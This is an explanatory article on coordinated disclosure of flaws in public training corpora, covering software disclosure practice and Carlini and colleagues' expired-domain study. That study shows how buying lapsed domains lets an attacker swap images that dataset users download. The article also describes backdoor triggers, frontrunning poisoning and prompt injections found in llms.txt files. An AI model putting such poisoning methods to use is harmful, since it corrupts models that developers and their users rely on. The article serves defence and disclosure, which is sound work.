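# Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities in shared public training datasets

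## Shared training corpora and who relies on them

A training corpus is a large collection of text or images that developers use to train AI models. Many developers draw theirs from the same few public sources, such as Common Crawl's web crawls, copies of Wikipedia, and open image datasets like LAION-5B. These sources have flaws, some of which an attacker could exploit, and since the early 2020s researchers have been reporting them to the people who can fix them. Software engineers have an established procedure for reporting flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the finder privately tells those who can fix the flaw, then publishes on an agreed schedule. Training corpora have no equally established procedure, and much of the difficulty comes from how a corpus reaches its users.

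### Lists of addresses and stored snapshots

The maintainer of a dataset is the person or organisation that publishes it and can change it. Maintainers of web-sized corpora publish them in one of two forms. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these forms and revealed several of the vulnerabilities in such datasets.

The maintainer of a URL-list dataset publishes web addresses, each paired with a caption or label, but does not host the content. LAION-5B, from the German nonprofit LAION, has five billion pairs of image addresses and captions. The images total several hundred terabytes, and anyone who wants to train on them has to download them from the original websites. Storage cost is one reason for publishing this way; Carlini and colleagues also cite privacy and copyright. Users download whatever each address serves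 at the time, often with a third-party tool, and this may no longer be the image the maintainer originally collected.

A snapshot is a dated copy of a changing source's content. Wikipedia's regular dumps and Common Crawl's monthly releases are snapshots. Everyone who downloads a given release gets the same files, whenever they download it. Those files contain each page as it was when it was copied, so later corrections to the live page do not reach them.

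Most other text corpora build on Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 to give researchers and small businesses the kind of web data that usually only firms like Google had. Baack (2024) counted just three employees in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for Mozilla, but four engineers signed the latest release. According to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, that release holds 2.20 billion web pages, or 382 tebibytes (TiB) uncompressed, collected from 41.2 million hosts between 6 and 19 November. The pages come in three parallel sets of 100,000 files: WARC files with the full server responses (88 TiB compressed), WAT files with metadata (14 TiB), and WET files with only the extracted text (6 TiB).

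Common Crawl's home page, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, gives the archive's size as over 300 billion pages and its growth as 3–5 billion new pages a month. The growth figure looks out of date. According to Common Crawl's announcements, the 2026 releases have contained 1.97 to 2.3 billion pages each, and only 768 million of November's addresses were new to the archive. The archive also doesn't cover the whole web. Baack found that the crawler favours domains that many others link to, and that sites such as Facebook and the New York Times block it from most or all of their pages. The crawler also truncates files larger than 5 MiB, a limit that was 1 MiB before March 2025.

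### From one web page to a trained model

Suppose a hobbyist posts instructions for building a bread oven. The hobbyist controls the page and can edit it, delete it or tell Common Crawl's crawler to stay away. If the crawler copies the page first, the copy goes into that month's snapshot, and Common Crawl controls that copy from then on. According to Baack, Common Crawl deliberately keeps curation minimal. For instance, it leaves hate speech in because some researchers want to study it.

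Raw snapshots contain too much junk for training, so somebody has to filter them. The result is a derived dataset, meaning one made by filtering, sampling or combining earlier ones. An example is FineWeb, a large cleaned corpus that the company Hugging Face makes from Common Crawl. FineWeb's makers decide whether to keep the oven page, and other teams may then decide again, since Ultra-FineWeb and FineWeb-ProX are both further selections from FineWeb. Baack thought the popular filtered versions of Common Crawl failed to remove most problem content, because their makers often concentrated on pornography and menu text and left many other kinds alone.

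A dataset host, a platform that stores and serves datasets made by others, then offers the result for download. Hugging Face is the best known, and in this example it is both maintainer and host. A host can take a dataset down but does not normally write or vet its contents. Common Crawl's own files are on Amazon's cloud storage, and according to Common Crawl, parts of them have also been on Hugging Face since April 2026. With a URL-list dataset, the host serves only the list. The downloader tool then fetches the content from the original websites, so whoever writes that tool has a lot of influence over whether anyone checks the downloaded content.

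The last party is the downstream developer, who trains a model on a shared corpus or on a dataset derived from it. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes this step in unusual detail for Marin, an open model project. Marin's team starts from 152 open datasets with 25.25 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Most of that volume comes from four producers: the research institute AI2, the chip company NVIDIA, Hugging Face, and the EU's HPLT language project. These producers draw on Common Crawl, the Internet Archive and the Software Heritage archive of source code. Held found that many of the datasets largely duplicate one another. Removing the repeats cut 2.33 billion of 18.71 billion documents, about one in eight.

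The overlap matters to anyone trying to remove content from a corpus. *UltraX* (2026), which tests a method for refining training text, draws 20 billion tokens from each of five corpora. Three of the five come from FineWeb, and a fourth, RedPajama-v2, consists of processed Common Crawl snapshots. The oven page could therefore appear in four of the corpora, and deleting it from one would leave the other three copies in place.

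Developers also differ in whether they read datasets from the original maintainer or keep their own copies. Marin's team does not republish the data it uses. Its software records the version of each dataset, where it can, and reads from the maintainer's copy, so an upstream takedown takes effect the next time someone runs the pipeline. Held acknowledges that outsiders therefore cannot always rebuild the corpus exactly. A developer who keeps a private copy can rebuild it exactly, but upstream takedowns do not automatically reach that copy. Under either approach, a takedown does not change a model that has already finished training.

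### How much rests on the same sources

GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT, is the usual example of a model that depends on a shared corpus. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, says about 60% of its training data came from Common Crawl, while Baack says over 80%. Both are right, because filtered Common Crawl text made up over 80% of the tokens OpenAI assembled but only about 60% of the training mix, since OpenAI sampled it less heavily than books and Wikipedia. Such weighting is still standard. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes mixtures that favour Wikipedia, books and other curated sources. A flaw in a Wikipedia dump may therefore affect a model more than Wikipedia's size suggests.

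Baack also surveyed 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 and found that 64% used at least one filtered version of Common Crawl. The true share may well be higher, since some of the best-known models came with no information about their data.

It is harder to tell how much the leading companies still depend on Common Crawl. Hall writes that they have "seemingly" moved on to their own crawlers, and cites a report by the network company Cloudflare that over half of crawler traffic is for AI. That is evidence of a lot of crawling, but it does not show that the same companies have stopped using the public archive or removed older public data from their training mixtures.

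Open models clearly depend on public data. Hall reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron and Marin's own models take the vast majority of their pretraining data from public sources of this sort. RedPajama-v2 alone has about 30 trillion tokens, and Held says recent open-weight models train on 15 to 40 trillion. Reliance on public data extends beyond English. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) covers eleven open Chinese corpora, at least four of which (OSCAR, mC4, HPLT 3.0 and MAP-CC) contain text from Common Crawl.

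### What developers disclose

Outsiders can trace these connections only where developers publish them. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) sorts models into three groups by openness. Developers of proprietary models keep both the model and its data private. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, but usually not its training corpus. A few projects release everything, including AI2's OLMo, which published its first models with their full pretraining dataset, Dolma. Baack found no information about the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 2, though Llama 2 is an open-weight model.

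California and the European Union have since begun to require summaries of what training datasets contain (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). California's law, AB 2013, requires a high-level summary. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that this summary may give a dataset's source and collection period, but that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works. The developer xAI is challenging the law, and the federal appeals court had published no decision by 28 November 2026. Someone who has found a flaw in one month's snapshot, or in one derived dataset, could use such a summary to narrow down which developers might have trained on the flawed part, but probably not to identify them with certainty.

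### Data poisoning and other flaws

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change how the resulting model behaves. The attacker may want the model to make a specific error, or may plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears in the input. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, give the example of an intrusion detector that lets through any network traffic carrying the attacker's trigger. Models tolerate a lot of random error in their data but much less deliberate error. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning 0.001% of a dataset was enough for some attacks, which would be 50,000 images in a dataset the size of LAION-5B. However, those experiments assumed that the attacker could already alter the corpus, and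 in 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Reese and colleagues call completely removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance an unsolved problem, which is a strong reason to deal with the flaw while it is still in the corpus.

Finders have to deal with four kinds of flaw in a corpus, not all of which involve poisoning. The kind of flaw largely determines who can repair it.

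Users of a dataset distributed as a list of URLs cannot tell whether a downloaded image is the one the maintainer listed unless the maintainer also publishes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. Carlini and colleagues found such checks in very few datasets and in no modern ones. Split-view poisoning is an attack that relies on content changing at a listed address after the maintainer collected it. Maintainers and developers of downloader tools have to address this weakness together, since a published hash only helps if the tool compares it with the downloaded file.

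Hashes do not prevent a snapshot from capturing short-lived bad content. Wikipedia's editors revert vandalism within a few minutes on average, but a dump that copies the article during those minutes keeps the vandalised text, and the user's copy would still match the published hash. Deliberately getting bad content into a snapshot this way is called frontrunning poisoning. Fixing the problem is mostly up to the maintainer, who decides how the content is copied and what goes into the finished snapshot.

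Harmful or secret material can enter a corpus without an attacker. People put illegal images, passwords and home addresses online, and crawlers collect them. Some of the material is deliberately hostile. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covers 584,107 llms.txt files, which websites post to provide information for AI systems. It reports that a few contained prompt injections, text written to hijack an AI system that reads it. A maintainer can delete such material from the official copy, but each maintainer of a derived dataset then has to do the same. Whoever finds the material also has to decide how much detail to publish, because a precise public report could help others find it.

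Faults in the software that downloads, unpacks and loads datasets are ordinary bugs. For example, a malformed file might cause a loading program to run an attacker's code on the developer's machine. The program's maintainers can release a fix and users can install it, as they would for a web browser. Existing disclosure procedures work well for these bugs but less well for the other three cases, where the data needs repair and other people have already copied, filtered and published it under new names.

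This leaves the problem of whom to tell. Common Crawl offers its files for download over the ordinary web as well as through Amazon, so it has no list of users to notify. Baack suggested that it require AI developers to credit their use of the archive, which would at least leave a public record. A finder can notify the maintainers, as Carlini and colleagues did for all ten datasets in their study, and can perhaps identify the best-known derived datasets from published papers, but not the rest. Developers further downstream depend on such warnings because, as Reese and colleagues point out, no single organisation can realistically vet all the public data it uses. But a team that trained on a selection from FineWeb two years ago may be unknown to both Common Crawl and the person who finds a flaw in it.

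## How coordinated disclosure works in open-source software

People who find software bugs also have trouble working out whom to tell, but they can draw on decades of practice and several written guides. The most detailed guide comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates disclosures. The formal standard is ISO/IEC 29147, which ISO (2018) published for vendors and has now marked for revision. Its companion, ISO/IEC 30111, covers what a vendor does between receiving a report and publishing. Both standards mainly deal with one finder reporting to one company. For flaws that affect many organisations at once, the usual reference is *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) from FIRST, an international association of security response teams.

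### From private report to installed fix

CERT/CC divides the work among five roles. The finder discovers the flaw. The reporter, often the same person, tells the vendor, which is whoever created or maintains the product. A coordinator can help them reach each other and any other affected parties. The deployer installs the fix. In open-source software, the vendor is often a few volunteers, usually called maintainers.

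The process starts with a private report that contains enough evidence for the maintainer to reproduce the problem. FIRST asks vendors to publish a contact for such reports, such as a dedicated email address or a security page on their website. A finder who cannot reach the maintainer, or who does not want to manage the process, can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. CERT/CC checks each report before contacting the vendor and turns down some valid ones because they are minor or it lacks the time.

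The maintainer then acknowledges the report. This matters because a vendor's silence is one of the reasons FIRST lists for finders going public early. According to CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a vendor who was in contact counts as non-responsive after at least two weeks without a reply, provided that the agreed publication date has also passed. If the two sides never agreed on a date, the wait is six weeks. The reporter may then publish, and CERT/CC recommends sending the vendor a copy a few days beforehand.

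The maintainer then tries to confirm the report. Many reports describe problems the maintainer already knows about or are too vague to reproduce, according to CERT/CC's *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure*, and even valid ones compete for the maintainer's time. If the flaw is in a library that the product uses, the maintainer can redirect the reporter to the library's developers or contact them directly. If the maintainer doesn't confirm the flaw and declines to act, CERT/CC considers the reporter free to publish.

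The maintainer then develops and tests a fix. In CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the reporter confirms that the fix works. The fix is usually a patch to the code, but FIRST also counts configuration changes and documentation corrections. FIRST recommends keeping security fixes separate from new features where possible, since many users delay updates for fear that something will break.

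Most Linux users get their programs from a distribution, such as Debian or Ubuntu, whose staff or volunteers package thousands of programs and ship their own builds. A program's maintainers can therefore give distributors early notice of a flaw through linux-distros, a private mailing list run by the security project Openwall. According to Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, twenty distributors are on it, and a sister list adds several other Unix-like systems. Openwall asks people reporting a flaw to consider telling the program's maintainers first, so that a fix is ready for the distributors to apply. Reporters must do this for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

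The maintainer releases the fixed version and publishes an advisory, a public notice of what the flaw affects and what users should do. The contents pages of the standard's American edition, ANSI's *INCITS/ISO/IEC 29147:2018 (2019)* (2019), list the elements of a good advisory, including affected products, impact, severity, remediation and an identifier. This is usually a CVE identifier, a unique public number for the flaw. Anyone who used linux-distros must also post to its public counterpart, oss-security, with enough detail for outsiders to fix the problem. Reporters may hold back a working exploit at first, but Openwall encourages them to publish it within 30 days.

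The curl project, which makes a widely used download tool, followed these last steps in June 2026. It warned distributors about 18 forthcoming advisories on 17 June and published them with version 8.21.0 on 24 June, according to the list's statistics (Openwall, 2026).

Willis (2025) of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, points out that users are still vulnerable until they install the update.

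### Embargoes and why their lengths differ

An embargo is the agreed period during which a reported flaw stays private. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* says only "It depends" about how long an embargo should last, and organisations have set very different limits.

CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that large organisations already find this deadline hard to meet, so a shorter one would not achieve much. Waiting indefinitely for a fix would not work either, because finders with no prospect of responsible publication often publish on their own to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC allows more time for changes to standards or core parts of an operating system, and less when attackers are already using the flaw.

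Google's Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a vulnerability. TechRadar's *Google says it will start disclosing security issues much quicker than before* describes the full rule as "90+30". If the vendor produces a fix in time, users get another 30 days to install it before the team publishes the details. The 90-day deadline still applied in the latest update of Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026), which lists a deadline of 28 January 2027 for flaws reported to Apple on 30 October 2026.

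The linux-distros list allows at most 14 days before publication, and Openwall prefers less than seven. Under Openwall (2012), the limit extended to 19 days if a report arrived on a Thursday or Friday, so that publication could fall early in the week. The difference between the 14-day limit and Project Zero's 90-day limit is smaller than it looks, because the two periods start at different stages. Project Zero's 90 days have to cover investigating the flaw and writing the fix, while a flaw that reaches linux-distros should already have a fix, so the distributors only need to build and test their packages.

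An attacker or another researcher who is not bound by the embargo may find the same flaw at any time, so CERT/CC treats every agreed disclosure date as provisional. It recommends publishing early if there is evidence of exploitation or if the vendor is acting in bad faith. It would wait longer if the vendor is making honest progress, or if someone discovers late in the process that more products depend on the faulty code.

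The guides disagree about whether to announce that a flaw exists before describing it. CERT/CC advises "Don't tease", because in its experience a skilled person who knows that some feature of a product is vulnerable can find the flaw unaided. FIRST considers advance notice a reasonable compromise when too many vendors are involved to keep a secret. The notice would name the product and the worst-case impact but not the type of flaw. Project Zero has also given advance notice since July 2025, listing the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. These positions differ less than they seem to, because an entry such as "macOS Frameworks" covers a huge amount of code and helps an attacker far less than the name of a feature would.

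### Early notice and the people who do not get it

Distributors should hear about a flaw before the maintainer publishes the fix. Otherwise, attackers can study the fix while distributors are still building packages. FIRST also warns that one vendor's fix can reveal the same flaw in another vendor's product. Early notice also helps coordinators such as CERT/CC, which uses it to prepare accurate instructions for the public. CERT/CC cites Meltdown, a flaw in computer processors, as a case where notice came too late.

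Openwall tries to limit the list to distributors who can use the advance notice. A member must have users outside its own organisation and at least a year's record of releasing fixes within ten days of a vulnerability becoming public. A distribution that only rebuilds another one has to explain why membership would speed up its fixes. Members may share information only with colleagues who need it to prepare the fix. They may not warn customers or protect them by installing an undocumented fix, although in rare extreme cases they can protect their own most essential systems.

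Even with such rules, secrets leak more easily as more people know them. CERT/CC therefore recommends shorter embargoes for larger cases, although it also finds that these cases take longer to fix. Embargoes are also unfair to users of an uninvited vendor's product, who stay exposed for longer than everyone else. According to a working-group draft from the NTIA (2015), a US government agency, the slowest vendor can determine when fixes come out. Faster vendors hold back their fixes because they fear exclusion from the next embargo. OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, refused to wait for embargoes at all.

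Strict limits also have side effects. Solar Designer (2023), who runs linux-distros, quoted a former list member from the Linux distributor SUSE who considered the 14-day maximum the list's main problem, because people were sharing information privately beforehand and bringing it to the list only at the end. Another problem is that open-source developers often work in public. Jason, a contributor to oss-security, argued that once a fix is in a public repository, attackers who read the change log already have the information, so delaying the announcement keeps it only from everyone else. Openwall largely agrees and normally treats a flaw as public once its fix is public.

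How far early notice can reach depends on where the flaw is. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* distinguishes vertical from horizontal supply chains. In a vertical chain, many products include the same faulty library. The library's developers write one fix, and the makers of those products have to incorporate it. On Android phones, for example, a library fix may pass through Google, the phone's manufacturer and the mobile network before it reaches the owner, and each step lowers the chance that it arrives in time or at all.

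In a horizontal chain, many developers have made the same mistake independently or copied it from the same tutorial, and each has to write a separate fix. CERT/CC found more than 23,000 Android apps with faulty checks on encrypted connections and coordinated with thousands of vendors. Information can spread poorly in such cases. In an example from FIRST, one program for DNS, the internet's address system, had a defence against a serious weakness from 1999, but many others lacked it until 2008, when a practical attack appeared.

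Maintainers often do not know who their downstream vendors are. CERT/CC regards this as an argument for a short embargo and wide publicity, because unknown vendors learn of the vulnerability and make themselves known only after publication. They do not get the head start given to vendors notified during the embargo, but a longer embargo would not give them one either.

### Heartbleed, April 2014

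Heartbleed is probably the best-known example of multi-party disclosure going wrong. It was a bug in OpenSSL, a library that much of the web used for encryption, and it let attackers read fragments of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys. Google's security team reported it to OpenSSL on 1 April 2014, and OpenSSL planned to publish on 9 April. Some large companies knew about the bug in advance, but most Linux distributors did not. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, fixed its systems the week before publication.

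Meanwhile the Finnish company Codenomicon had found the same bug, and its report reached OpenSSL through Finland's national cyber security centre on 7 April. According to CERT/CC's *Independent Discovery*, the OpenSSL team suspected a leak and published the fix that same day, two days ahead of plan. Distributors had to build packages while attackers were already reading the announcement, and Yahoo's servers were still exposing users' passwords the next day. CERT/CC also describes some confusion over the bug's name, with a second CVE identifier issued and then retracted.

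CERT/CC calls this a coordination failure and thinks better coordination could have made more fixes available on the day the bug became public. That seems right, but publishing early was defensible because two teams had found the bug at about the same time, so others might have found it too. The more serious mistake was leaving most distributors uninformed for the six days before the second report arrived. Six days is close to the week's notice that linux-distros members usually get.

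Users then took years to install the fix. Robert Graham of Errata Security scanned the internet for vulnerable servers and counted about 600,000 just after the announcement, 318,000 a month later, and 309,000 in late June. The search engine Shodan still found nearly 200,000 vulnerable services in January 2017.

OpenSSL now gives more warning before it releases security fixes. FIRST cites OpenSSL's announcement on 28 April 2016 that it would release fixes for serious flaws on 3 May, which gave everyone five days to prepare. In 2026 the project reported flaws to the linux-distros mailing list on 13 January, 24 March and 26 May, and Openwall recorded publication two weeks later each time.

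### AI-found bugs and the 2026 debate

On 28 April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, asked the oss-security list whether embargoes still made sense. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) starts from a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using large language models (LLMs). Stanley also worried about leaks, because researchers, and maintainers writing fixes, were typing details of secret flaws into public AI services. The operators may train later models on those details, and the models might then reveal them to other users. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could easily rediscover a flaw found with an LLM, and to stop embargoing such flaws.

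Dahlman (2026) replied that this kind of leak matters little because developers take far longer than 14 days to train a major model. Colleagues similarly told Stanley that new data takes an estimated six months or so to reach a public model, well beyond OpenStack's 90-day maximum. But Stanley did not trust every service to stay that slow. Dahlman saw more danger in AI coding tools, some of which could read files on a developer's machine without asking.

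The argument about rediscovery is harder to settle. Estimates varied widely before the current wave of AI tools. CERT/CC cites one study in which several parties had independently found 15 of 668 flaws in Chrome, or 2.25%. It also cites a study by Herr and Schneier that put the yearly rediscovery rate at 11–20% for browsers and 22% for Android. These figures probably understate the risk now. Researchers who use the same model to search the same code are likely to find some of the same bugs, so their discoveries are less independent than those of people working by hand.

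Dahlman answered that it depends on the effort involved. A bug that a small model finds on a desktop computer is easy for anyone to find, while one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing is not. Some of Stanley's colleagues similarly said that anybody can find any flaw given enough time and money. This is a good argument for judging reports individually, but it weakens as capable models get cheaper.

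Stanley and Dahlman also disagreed about whether publishing reports immediately would reduce the workload. Stanley reported that OpenStack's procedures were "bursting at the seams", and that handling so many reports in private was causing accidents that broke embargoes. If the reports were public, more developers could help. Many developers already relied on LLMs to write fixes and resisted being told not to use them on secret flaws. Dahlman thought that dropping embargoes would make things worse, because LLMs had sped up finding bugs much more than fixing them. Every public report would then interrupt people who were already behind, so maintainers should save such interruptions for real emergencies.

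Other contributors held firmer views. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, wrote that embargoes "now play against security" because users stay exposed to anyone who happens to find the same problem. Allard (2026) quoted the remark and thought embargoes had always been a bad idea. A contributor posting as ROI AI, quoted by Bachmeyer (2026), called publishing reports "absurd" because it puts maintainers under time pressure and helps attackers. By 20 May, Linux kernel developers and the makers of three major DNS servers seemed to share Stanley's doubts, according to Coopersmith (2026) of Oracle. Stanley settled on a moderate position of keeping embargoes for cases that need them and taking care with public AI services during an embargo.

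The linux-distros statistics show some of the strain. Openwall counted 139 embargoed reports from January to October 2026, with three in January and 22 in October. But the number of reports is a poor measure of the work, because one report can cover several flaws. The curl project sent six separate reports for six flaws in April, then a single report covering 18 flaws in June. The statistics also don't show how many of the flaws AI found.

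Two embargoes ended early in May, both within hours. On 7 May a reporter told the list about Dirty Frag, a flaw that gave ordinary users full control of machines running any major Linux distribution, and asked for a five-day embargo. The details were public about four hours later. A week after that, another kernel flaw went public in under three and a half hours, although disclosure was planned for 20 May. The longest delay of the year, almost 58 days, resulted from a report of supposed flaws in software that starts up Linux machines. The reporter had asked for a 90-day embargo, and the eventual public posting described the report as "AI slop".

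Still, most embargoes on the list lasted days rather than hours, with a median of 6.73 days. These figures exclude flaws that are already public, which go straight to oss-security, so we can't use them to tell how many maintainers have given up on embargoes.

### What the procedure depends on

A finder first needs to identify a maintainer who will answer. This is hard to do at scale, even for ordinary websites. In a 2016 study that CERT/CC quotes, Stock, Pellegrino and Rossow tried to notify the operators of many vulnerable sites and found that the main obstacle was locating a working contact. Sometimes the vendor no longer exists, which FIRST lists among the reasons a flaw stays unfixed.

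Version numbers let users check whether they have the faulty code without understanding the flaw. They also let users move to the latest version, which can protect them from a flaw before anyone recognises it as a security problem. OpenSSL fixed one bug in June 2015 but realised only in May 2016 that it was a security problem. Vendors who had moved to the latest version were safe from it eleven months before those who, as FIRST describes, applied only fixes labelled as security fixes.

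Coordinated disclosure also requires a patch that others can apply without redoing the work, and users who can install it. FIRST lists obstacles to installation, including products that are no longer supported, updates that do not install automatically, and users who do not know which components their systems contain. When the procedure works, installing the patch replaces the faulty code, and the user does not need to know what anyone else did with the old version.

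Training corpora only partly meet these conditions. A dated snapshot works much like a software version, but users with the same version of a URL-list dataset may have different images. Many makers of derived datasets are hard to identify, and correcting a corpus does not repair models already trained on it.

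## The expired-domain disclosure

In February 2023, Carlini and colleagues from Google, ETH Zurich, NVIDIA and Robust Intelligence released a preprint of their poisoning study, which described two flaws. One was in Wikipedia's dumps. The other, which makes split-view poisoning possible, is that the images at the addresses in a fixed URL list can change.

An attacker can replace those images because website owners only lease their domain names, usually for a year at a time. If an owner stops paying, anyone can register the domain and answer requests for the old site's images. Security researchers already knew that attackers had bought the lapsed domains of closed banks and of sites that supplied code to other websites, because people still trusted the old names and programs still loaded code from them. An attacker could also break into a working website or tamper with its traffic, but Carlini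 and colleagues studied only domains that had lapsed on their own.

### How much had lapsed

The team studied ten datasets. Three are older collections of face images labelled with people's names, and the other seven pair images with captions from the web. The team looked up every domain in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. The table gives the results, the number of complete downloads the team later observed, and what happened to each dataset's hashes.

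| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Downloads per month (at least) | Cryptographic hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 15 | Already had them |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 7 | Already had them |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 3 | None |
| Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M) | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 29 | Added after the report |
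| Conceptual 12M (CC12M) | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 33 | Added after the report |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 10 | Added after the report |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 7 | Added after the report |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 4 | Added after the report |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 2 | Added after the report |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 5 | Perceptual hashes only |

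Small shares of these huge datasets still amount to many images. About 24 million images in LAION-5B, which consists of LAION-2B-en, LAION-2B-multi and LAION-1B-nolang, were on expired domains.

Older datasets generally had more expired domains, but COYO-700M, released on 30 August 2022 while the team was writing its paper, was an exception. A larger share of it had expired than of CC3M, which was four years older. COYO's makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, so some of the first websites they visited were gone before anyone could download the list. A maintainer therefore can't solve the problem just by publishing new lists more often.

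Some expired domains are not for sale at a normal price, so the team counted only those that a registrar was offering directly and left out domains held by speculators. At August 2022 prices, $10,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. At least 0.01% of each dataset was available for under $60 a year. That share is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and six in PubFig.

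### Who was still downloading

These figures matter mainly if people are still downloading the datasets. To find out, the team bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged requests to them for six months, starting in August 2022.

About 15 million requests arrived each month, many of them from ordinary web crawlers. The team therefore counted a computer as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on the purchased domains and at least half of its requests to those domains were for that dataset. For CC3M, this ruled out about 97% of the IP addresses that had requested its images. The remaining computers mostly requested images in the order of the published list. That order is random, so it's hard to explain the pattern unless they were downloading the dataset from the list. Some finished within hours and others took weeks.

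The team counted over 800 complete downloads across the ten datasets, and could have altered images in any of them. The real number is probably higher, because the tests miss anyone who spreads a download over several IP addresses or uses only part of a dataset. LAION's billion-image lists rank low in the table because few people download them whole. Most people use a smaller selection such as LAION-Aesthetics, which comes almost entirely from LAION-2B-en. Someone downloading such a selection would have requested images from the purchased domains without being counted as a LAION user.

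About three quarters of the traffic in the logs carried the same outdated browser label, which was written into the code of img2dataset, a free tool for downloading lists of images. A repair to that tool might therefore reach most people.

### Keeping the measurement harmless

For six months the team could have carried out the attack it was describing. In slides for a later talk, Carlini and colleagues illustrated this with mock server code that sets "does_nicholas_feel_evil_today" to False. They wrote that anyone who had downloaded one of the datasets in that period had "trusted me not to poison you".

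The server answered every image request with a 404 error, the standard reply for a missing page. An unregistered domain would have supplied no image either, so downloaders lost nothing. The team had checked beforehand that the usual download tools skip an image after a 404. The team logged a hash of each visitor's IP address instead of the address itself.

Each purchased domain's home page had a notice saying that the domain was part of a research study and giving an email address for questions. The team offered to delete a visitor's data on request and to return the domain to its previous owner, who might have let it lapse by accident. Nobody had written to the team by the time of the paper. ETH Zurich's ethics board classed the study as exempt from full review. Google has no such board, so its specialists in areas such as law, privacy and security reviewed the plan.

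These precautions seem adequate for a study that had to observe real downloads, but they protected people only while the study ran. The notice said that the team would let each domain lapse again afterwards, and then someone else could register it. The team bought the domains to measure the problem, and a lasting fix had to come from the maintainers and toolmakers.

### Would it have worked, and had anyone done it?

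Controlling 0.01% of a dataset is dangerous only if it can change a model trained on it. Earlier experiments on models of this kind had used about three million images and let the attacker change both images and captions. Someone who buys an expired domain can replace the images but not the captions, which are part of the published list. It was therefore unclear whether the earlier results would apply, especially to a dataset a hundred times larger.

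Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M, so nobody else received an altered image. They replaced some of the images that a domain buyer could have controlled and trained a version of OpenCLIP, an open-source model that learns to match pictures with text. For each target they altered 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. One set of attacks tried to make the model label a chosen picture as an unrelated object, and this worked for six of ten targets. The other tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion reject a harmless picture as explicit, and this worked for nine of ten.

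This is good evidence that the flaw was serious, but the success rates are rough. They come from a single training run, with ten targets for each kind of attack. The simulation also allowed the attacker to spend up to $1,000 on each kind, so the team did not demonstrate a working attack for the widely quoted $60, which is the price of a small share of the data. Each attack targeted one particular picture, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone who bought domains could make a model worse in general.

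The opportunity had existed for years, so the team also looked for signs that someone had already used it. It searched for domains that had changed owner since a dataset's release and now served different images. For CC3M, the team could compare against the original images. Among domains with more than ten images in that dataset, only one clearly met both conditions, and it belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison, which flagged any change to a file, added two more domains. Both still had the same owners, who had briefly let the registration lapse and had saved their images in a new format.

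The check on LAION-400M was less thorough because nobody had saved the original image files. The team had only embeddings, a CLIP model's numerical summaries of each image's content. It compared these with its own downloads from April and August 2022 and found 175 million and 183 million changed images respectively, each over 40% of the dataset. Nearly all of the differences had appeared by April, which suggests that some came from how the images were processed, not from changes to the websites. The team looked at a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none seemed malicious.

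The search found no sign of a real attack in CC3M or LAION-400M. It could still have missed one, because it skipped small domains in CC3M and relied on a sample for LAION-400M. It would also have missed a domain buyer who served altered images for a while and then stopped. The team did not report a similar search of the other eight datasets.

### The reports and the repairs

The team contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets and suggested that they publish a standard cryptographic hash, SHA-256, for every image. The maintainer adds each image's hash to the list beside its address and caption, and the user's download tool compares it with the hash of the file it receives. The tool discards the image if the hashes differ. Matching hashes mean the files are identical, since nobody knows how to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

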